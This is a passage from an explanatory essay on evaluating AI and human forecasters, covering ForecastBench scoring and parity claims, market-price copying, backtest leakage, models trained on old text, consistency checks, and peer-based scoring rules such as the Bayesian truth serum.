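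The number of questions needed goes back up when the questions are related. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions contain about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 860 questions are equivalent to about 156 independent ones.

Errors in election forecasts are often correlated, because polls that miss in one state often miss in the same direction elsewhere. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, compared them with prices on the betting site Polymarket for 16 US Senate races in November 2026. According to its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.15, it would take about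 380 independent questions to distinguish a gap that size from chance. The company published before Alaska had finished counting, and calculated that a different winner there would raise the superforecasters' score to 0.108, an increase larger than their lead.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known attempt to compare AI forecasters with superforecasters. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls questions like these the ideal test of a forecaster, since tests on past events risk leaking the answers.

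Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data. They ask, for example, whether a share price, a temperature or a count of violent incidents will be higher on a given date than it is now. Each question can have up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Outcomes for the same question are also correlated, because a share price that is up after 30 days is more likely to be up after 90. In Murphy's sample, 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes to score, but far fewer than 591 independent ones.

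The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. Entrants in the main tournament see the platform's probability from ten days before the deadline. They can use any method, including web search, specially trained models and averages of several models.

The institute checks for outcomes every night. It can't simply compare average Brier scores, because entrants who joined at different times answered different questions. As Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains, it therefore adjusts for difficulty:

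*adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty*

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day of the deadline. Suppose the price was 60%, a tool forecast 70%, and the event happened. The tool scores 0.09 and the market 0.16, so the tool gets −0.07 before the average is added back. If the event had not happened, the tool would have scored 0.13 worse than the market. For dataset questions, which have no market, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how all the forecasters did.

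Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as 100 × (1 − √score). Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. A reader pointed out that the index isn't strictly proper, since for a single question it depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed but said this doesn't affect the ranking. Murphy notes that the problem shrinks as the number of questions grows.

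New entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, so that enough questions can resolve. A preliminary leaderboard shows results on dataset questions, typically after about ten days. The overall score is a plain average of the dataset and market scores, regardless of how many questions each one covers.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper by Ezra Karger and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, compared humans and language models on 200 questions. The human forecasts came from 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. They beat the best model with a p-value below 0.001, so if the two were equally accurate, a lead this large would arise by luck less than once in a thousand times.

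The models then improved steadily. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117. A preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 reached 0.102 a year later, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. If the trend continued, the gap would close in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

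The two leading AI entries used quite different methods. xAI gave Grok the question, along with Grok's ordinary search and programming tools, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a longer process that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for news, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If the combined forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it and can adjust it. This review improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

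*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had earlier presented a system that its developers said matched expert forecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against treating such early results as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster, and calls for more live tournaments. One result it examines, a score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, comes from just two rounds whose outcomes were already known.

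In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had the best overall score of any AI entry and ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters overall, and found one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

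These p-values mean that the data could not distinguish the systems from the superforecasters, but they do not show that the two are equally good. A test with very few questions would fail to distinguish between almost any two forecasters. To establish parity, the institute would have to show that the confidence interval for the difference in scores includes only differences too small to matter. The institute does say that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

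### Objections to the comparison

A human score from 2024 is weak evidence for a claim about 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research on superforecasting found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts part of the criticism, listing as a caveat that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and they make up half of the superforecasters' overall score.

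A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post thought its comparison was unfair because it compared a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members' forecasts. The objection is weaker for Cassi, which combines several models.

Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty used in the adjustment formula. Scores from the same day remain comparable, but it would be a mistake for a builder to compare her tool's August score with the human score from April.

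Teams can also enter many versions of a system, and the best score will usually be partly due to luck. If 20 tools are equally accurate and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.01, the best will on average look almost 0.02 better than it is. That is more than the gap between Grok and the superforecasters in early 2026. Early leads can also disappear. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. The 50-day wait reduces the problem of misleading early leads, but it can't remove the advantage of entering often.

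The institute says dataset questions may also favour language models, because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often things usually happen. It considers market questions a better test in some ways, since they often call for judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions rely just as heavily on data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It adds that developers now know the templates and sources for the dataset questions and can prepare for them. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026 and to add questions answered with a range of values instead of yes or no.

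Some dataset questions are also less informative than others. In Murphy's tests, no method beat chance on share prices, which move almost at random, and every method did well on questions about conflict data and Wikipedia, where the outcome is nearly always the same.

### Copying the market price

When a question comes from a prediction market, the market price is often already a good forecast, so a tool that sees the price can get a respectable score by copying it, without adding anything. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

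Dominus calculated that in August 2026, an entrant that submitted the market price it had seen, unchanged, would have scored 70.9 on the market index. The institute runs some models both with and without the price. Without it, these models typically scored 51.5, close to the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, which is still less than they would have scored by copying it.

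Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to leave these uncorrected because other people had already named both. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score, and the two analyses shared much of their data, so Cassi's p-value is probably too low.

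Copying the price can't by itself explain Cassi's position, because Cassi scored about 5.7 points higher than the copied price. Copying a fresh price on the day of the deadline would have added only 1.3 points. The superforecasters also had the price, and their notes show that they used it.

General-purpose models look weaker. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found that these models add close to zero information to the market price, and that larger models add no more than smaller ones. In the one round with human forecasts available, superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models.

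Murphy compared several systems with a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline submits the market price for market questions and the historical frequency for dataset questions, and it scored 69.9 overall. Cassi's system and Grok averaged less than two points above it across the rounds they had entered, and neither difference was statistically significant. Murphy's own system, which keeps a running summary of the evidence and its current probability, beat the baseline by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Most of the reliable improvement came from dataset questions. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions alone was not statistically significant, even with 200 questions.

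In response to the charge that its scores reward copying, the institute says it chose the market price as the measure of difficulty so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. Dominus accepts this and asks only that the leaderboard show the score from copying the market price as a line. Whether copying matters depends on what the tool is for. A user who wants the best available probability on an election has no reason to object if the tool reads the market. But someone who wants to know whether a local supplier will go bankrupt has no market to consult, so a score that the tool earned when it could see the market price is of little use to her.

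### Newer comparisons with people

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but no results had appeared by early December. Metaculus runs a smaller series, FutureEval, that recruits professional forecasters each season.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a comparison that handles several of the problems above. Ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, but the professionals could see and discuss one another's. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so that picking bots that got lucky on these 99 couldn't inflate the team's score.

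For a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the professionals' probability. Zero means a tie. A score of −1.25 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, extended the series on 1 December:

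| Season | Bot team against professionals | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The bots had almost closed the gap by spring. The interval also narrowed, as expected when two teams give similar forecasts. At the spring level of noise, a gap of 1.25 points would need about 830 shared questions to reach significance, and a gap of 0.26 would need about 19,000, so another season of the same length is unlikely to show who is better. In the summer, though, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

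Other results from 2026 also suggest a close contest between AI and human forecasters. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems.

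Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters. He limits this claim to traditional questions. On conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse, and the experts he consulted still rated AI systems below top superforecasters.

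### Training on resolved questions

Developers can use resolved questions to train a tool as well as test it. They can use the same kind of reinforcement learning as for coding agents, with the negative of each attempt's Brier score as the reward.

An outcome is a much noisier guide than a test result, though. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. A forecast of 90% will score better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is most of the time. The 70% forecast scores better on average only because the 90% forecast scores so badly in the remaining 30% of cases. A single question therefore often moves the model in the wrong direction, and it takes a large number of questions to move it towards 70%. ForecastBench releases about 13,000 questions a year, and many take months or years to resolve, so builders who want more have to use past events without giving the model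 access to the answers.

Lightning Rod, a forecasting company, took this approach with Foresight-32B, a fairly small model. On the April 2026 leaderboard it had an overall index of 67.2, level with GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model that received the market price but couldn't search. This is an achievement for a model of its size, but it did less well in Murphy's comparison. In the round it had entered, Foresight-32B scored 1.5 points below the baseline that uses no language model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Murphy's system beat it by 5.6 points, using a general-purpose language model without further training. However, that model was newer, the test used past questions, and Murphy had used resolved questions to calibrate the system's final probabilities.

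Newer trained models may do better. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) says that the company's Foresight-V4, which runs on a single graphics processor, comes close to superforecasters. Three entries from Torchcast, another developer, led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. They combine commercial models with ones that Torchcast trained, so their rank doesn't show how much the training contributed.

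Most leading bots seem to rely on general-purpose models. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of outside bots in its spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. Small corrections applied after a model makes its forecasts have had mixed results. Murphy found small gains from Platt scaling with one model in preliminary tests, but no clear overall gain with the stronger model used for the main results.

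## Judging answers that cannot be checked in time

Some outcomes, such as whether Scotland will be independent in 2056, come too late to help a builder improve her tool. Others can never be observed, such as what a city's traffic would have been without the congestion fee it adopted. The worth of a research idea may take decades to emerge, or may never emerge if nobody pursues the idea. To improve a tool on such questions, builders have to use a substitute for the missing answer.

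### Short-range accuracy as evidence

The simplest substitute is to score tools on questions that resolve soon and trust the best scorer on questions that resolve late. This assumes that the same skill works for both. A forecaster who knows how often borders have moved in the past century can use that knowledge to predict changes next year or in 2056, but if a forecaster does well by following the news closely, that advantage may fade within months.

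Old long-range forecasts could test the assumption, but few are usable. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that historical forecasts were often too imprecise to assess. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for instance if the agency that measured the variable stops doing so reliably.

The best evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them once 25 years had passed, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The table gives the average Brier scores (lower is better) for specialists in each subject, the other forecasters,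 and a rule that always predicts no change.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

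Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the forecasters still beat the simple rule at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were slightly ahead at 5 years and further ahead at 25. They had given an average 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any range. So on the one subject where specialists led at short range, they also led at long range. This is encouraging for using short-range accuracy as a substitute for long-range accuracy, but one subject is limited evidence.

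The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear result depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, so the results are weak evidence about faster-changing questions, such as who will lead a country in 25 years.

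History also runs only once, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% over the next ten years, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war came, and the specialists scored better on the war questions, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from the record whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing forecasters on simulations of complex systems such as battlefields or markets, because researchers can run a simulation many times and learn the true probabilities. Repeated runs could also answer "what if" questions, though only about the simulated world.

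A larger and more recent tournament gives a less encouraging result. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated both near-term events and the risk of global catastrophes by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about the long-term risks, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

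The result might change as more questions resolve, since the main groups of participants hardly differed in accuracy. But it shows that a short-range score helps with a long-range dispute only if the better scorers take a different side from the worse ones. The tournament also showed that skilled forecasters can still misjudge an unfamiliar subject. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

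### Backtesting

In a backtest, a researcher gives a forecaster only the information available on some past date and asks about events that have happened since. The answers are already known, so in principle a researcher can test a thirty-year forecast in an afternoon. The method works only if the forecaster doesn't know what happened, and a language model has usually been trained on text about it.

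*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways that answers can leak into a backtest, including through the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher in 2024 backtests a model on questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If the answer were no, the question would still be open, so the model can deduce that the answer is yes from the fact that it is being backtested. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced from their timing.

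Questions written after the event from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions by using such clues.

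Search engines can also reveal later information, even when a researcher restricts a search to pages from before a given date. Site owners update old pages without changing the date, and today's ranking software reflects which old topics later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Murphy used four layers of protection, including a model that screened each search result for later information and a block on websites that reveal outcomes. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the results that got through.

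The model's own memory is harder to control. Developers publish a cutoff date for training data, but they intend it as guidance for users, and some models have a little information about later events. Asking the model what it knows is not a reliable check. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a paper on financial backtests, describes a case where GPT-5 said it did not know an outcome and then produced the correct value.

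Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions about events before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models did much better on the earlier events, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of that gap. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later facts, so a researcher reading it would have found nothing wrong.

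Part of the remaining gap could arise because models legitimately know more about the world just before and just after their cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events, a pattern auditors usually take as a sign of leakage. Li and colleagues have better evidence of leakage. They compared two models on questions from late 2024, which fell before one model's cutoff and after the other's. The model with the later cutoff scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen.

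A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie suppose that leaked information pulls an honest forecast *h* part of the way towards the outcome *o*, so that the model reports

*p = (1 − w)h + wo*

where *w* runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full memory). The error shrinks from *h* − *o* to (1 − *w*)(*h* − *o*), so the Brier score shrinks by a factor of (1 − *w*)². Suppose a model would honestly have said 40% and the event happened. Its score would have been 0.36. If a half-remembered headline pulls it halfway to the truth, it says 70% and scores 0.09. Half of the leak has produced three-quarters of the benefit. The distortion is largest on surprising events, which are also the ones that best separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

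Zhang and Stadie think researchers should keep using backtests. Without leakage, a model's accuracy should change gradually with the date of the event, so a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff suggests a leak. Researchers can also compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. In five models whose scores had looked suspicious, these methods detected no significant leakage at the dates tested. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the search problem by replaying prediction-market questions with a frozen archive of Reddit posts from before the chosen date. The archive helped most models where people had discussed the event in advance, and hurt them where it held only speculation.

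### Models that have read only old text

The cleaner solution is to train a model only on text written up to the chosen date. Forethought recommends this as an investment in forecasting, since it would let researchers test methods on questions whose answers aren't in the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so researchers can already score the earliest on ten-year forecasts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. In principle, it could make thirty-year forecasts for 1960.

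Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult even here. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, or be wrongly dated. An early version of talkie could name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and the later version still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their collection of texts from 1700 to 1913. Because fine-tuning on modern examples of good answers would teach the model modern ideas, they built their examples from old documents and allowed each answer to use only words from its source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

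So far, tests of these models have mostly measured surprise, which is how improbable a text's wording is under the model. Levine and colleagues calculated it for talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that the cutoff largely worked, but surprise is a poor measure of foresight, because a description of a television broadcast would score high for its vocabulary alone.

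The models are also weak. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 43% right, while a smaller modern model got 77%. A forecasting method that helps a weak model may not help a strong one, and there isn't enough surviving text from before 1913 to train a model like today's best. Even a strong model trained on text up to 1930 could be tested against only one course of history, so a single misjudgement about the Second World War could make hundreds of its forecasts wrong.

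### Finished research as a test

Research ideas allow a different kind of backtest, because scientists have already tried many of them. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. They then trained a model on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks, and tested it on 1,585 other pairs, all published after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

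Their system, which could also search for earlier papers, chose correctly 77% of the time, while leading general-purpose models did no better than guessing. On a subset about language processing, the system got 64.4% right and human experts got 48.9%, which is roughly chance. Expert opinion may therefore be an unreliable signal for judging research ideas. The system was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas.

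Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal goes further by having an agent run the experiments that a model proposes, but every attempt takes computing time. Finished papers provide thousands of answers without any new experiments. However, researchers publish what worked, so the record contains few of the ideas that failed early and none of those that nobody tried. A tool trained on it learns to choose between ideas that were good enough to publish. It also learns which idea scored higher, which isn't the same as which was more valuable, because a method that scores two points lower on a benchmark may start a new field while the higher-scoring one leads nowhere.

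Citation counts are an attempt to measure that wider worth. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 700,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They matched the papers in each pair by field and date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They then used this model to provide the reward for training a second model to propose ideas.

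A citation shows that a later author found a paper worth mentioning. That author may have built on the paper, used its dataset, criticised it, or cited it because everyone does. Citations also arrive too late for some of the best work. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900, so a model trained on citations from the 1870s would have learned to pass over work like his. Bowkis and colleagues note that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas or have put huge effort into unproductive ones. When that happens, citation counts reflect the field's mistake. Predicting citations is a fair test of whether a tool can foresee what scientists will pay attention to, and attention is related to worth. But a tool optimised for predicted citations is rewarded for proposing whatever is in fashion.

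### Consistency checks

Some errors in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a tool gives a 30% chance that Scotland will be independent in 2056, and a 35% chance that it will be independent and using the euro. The second forecast requires Scotland to be independent, so its probability can't be higher than the first. At least one of the forecasts is wrong.

A trader could make money from the mistake. If the tool bets at its own odds, she can pay it £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if Scotland is independent, and sell the tool a £35 ticket that pays £100 if Scotland is independent and using the euro. She is £5 ahead, and whenever she has to pay out on the second ticket, she collects the same amount on the first. The tool can also improve its score without learning anything about Scotland. If it changes both forecasts to 32.5%, the sum of its two Brier scores falls whatever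 happens, though only from 0.2125 to 0.2113 if Scotland stays in the United Kingdom.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested AI models for contradictions on tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. A strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, which a record can't do. In a third test, a model deciding on bail released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to his criminal record.

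Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure for forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their software generates related questions, collects a model's forecasts, and calculates how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can profit by betting against both. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early indicator of accuracy, at least among models that nobody has trained to be consistent.

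The same approach works for subjects where no outcome will ever arrive. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes ACCoRD, a dataset within the index that tests whether a model's views on conceptual questions are consistent with each other. Separate copies of the model answer related questions, so no copy can adjust its answer to match another's. The questions ask for probabilities or an order of preference. AI models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints on the answers, of 18 types, and an automatic process checked them. The researchers then reviewed and approved 567, the only ones that count towards the index. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as good evidence that a model's reasoning about them can't be trusted by default.

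Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. To build one, start with a sensible forecaster that assigns a probability to every combination of events. Then swap each combination with its opposite:

| In 2056, Scotland is | Sensible forecaster | Mirrored forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and using the euro | 10% | 69% |
| Independent without the euro | 20% | 1% |
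| Using the euro but not independent | 1% | 20% |
| Neither | 69% | 10% |

The mirrored forecaster gives independence 70%, the euro 89%, and both together 69%. Its four probabilities add up to 100%, and it calculates every other answer from them, so no trader can exploit it and no consistency check will catch it. But if the sensible forecaster's probabilities are right, the mirrored forecaster's expected Brier score on the euro question is 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. People who interpret everything through one mistaken theory have a milder form of the same problem.

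Some checks also depend on assumptions about the world. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' answers with this rule and found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly as the period lengthened. But the rule holds only if the risk stays constant, and a forecaster who expects it to fall has good reason to depart from it. The nuclear specialists, who were more accurate, also seemed to follow the rule more closely, though the effect of expertise was not statistically significant.

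### Scoring answers against other people's answers

Answers can be scored against other people's answers when neither events nor logic can supply a score. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions with such slow feedback and need supplementing. One candidate is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters that can't communicate with each other, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and give better scores to closer predictions. On questions with known outcomes, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes themselves. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies, most of which no government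 would ever try, would affect deaths from COVID-19.

The method assumes that the best way to guess what careful strangers will say is to work out the truth. That's reasonable when both groups have the same evidence and nothing else to coordinate on, but it fails for someone who knows more than the others. Suppose a forecaster has private evidence that puts a risk at 30%, and she expects the other group to say 5%. If the penalty is the squared distance from their median, she can expect to lose 0.0625 points by answering 30% and none by answering 5%. The method also doesn't penalize errors that both groups share. For example, anyone who had to predict the superforecasters' view of AI and the Mathematical Olympiad would have scored best by saying about 2%.

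The economist Dražen Prelec found a way to reward unpopular opinions, which he published as *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. If she chooses answer *k*, her score is

*score = ln(xₖ / gₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)*

Here *xⱼ* is the share of people who actually choose answer *j*, *gⱼ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *pⱼ* is her own prediction. The second part is at its best, zero, when she predicts the shares exactly. The first part is positive when her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. (Prelec also allows the second part to carry a different weight.)

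To see why this favours honesty, suppose a large group of transport economists has to say whether a city's traffic would have fallen without its congestion fee. At first, they all think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the group believes the answer is yes. An economist who believes yes treats her own opinion as evidence about her colleagues. She raises the probability of the 60% case to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and predicts that half of the group will say yes. An economist who believes no lowers the probability of that case to one in three and predicts that a third will say yes.

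If 60% do believe yes and everyone is honest, the geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 42.5%. Yes is more common than predicted, and each person who chose it earns ln(0.6/0.425), or about 0.34. If only 20% believe yes, the same answer earns −0.59. Weighting the two cases by what each economist believes gives these expected values for the first part of the score:

| Honest opinion | If she answers yes | If she answers no |
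|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

The economist who believes yes and the one who believes no both do better by telling the truth, even though the first predicts that only half the group will agree with her and the second predicts that two-thirds will. This holds only if the group is large, its members share the same starting beliefs and draw the same lesson from holding the same opinion, and everyone else is honest. If they all agreed to swap yes and no in their answers and predictions, every score would stay the same. An economist who thinks of herself as eccentric also does not meet these conditions, because she won't take her own view as a sign of what others think.

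Even when the assumptions hold, the formula rewards sincerity, and sincere people can all be wrong for the same reason. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many Americans think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it's Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong, so they predict that they'll be outnumbered, and the correct answer ends up more popular than predicted. This method can find the correct answer when the majority is wrong, but only if a minority already knows it and understands why the others don't, and there may be no such minority for a question about Scotland in 2056.

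## Judging arguments and conceptual clarity

Prelec's methods can identify the capital of Pennsylvania because some people know it, but nobody knows in the same way what "autonomy" ought to mean. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no answer that anyone can realistically obtain and no widely accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. For example, whether a set of conditions on voting rules is self-contradictory is a mathematical question, but which conditions a good voting rule should meet is a conceptual one.

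A conceptual clarification proposes how to use a word or divide up a subject. It may separate two meanings that people confuse, or replace a vague concept with a more exact one. It succeeds if people who adopt it can settle, or at least state, questions that confused them before, without replacing them with different questions.

### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to replace a vague concept. He called this explication and described it in 1950 as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Before proposing a replacement, the philosopher explains informally which use of the word she means. In the debate about autonomy, this first step might resolve most of the disagreement, if one side turns out to mean a patient's right to refuse treatment and the other means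 freedom from manipulation.

Carnap judged a replacement for a concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to do the same job in most cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general truths, such as scientific laws or theorems. It should also be simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he treated fruitfulness as a matter of degree and used simplicity only to choose between proposals that met the other criteria.

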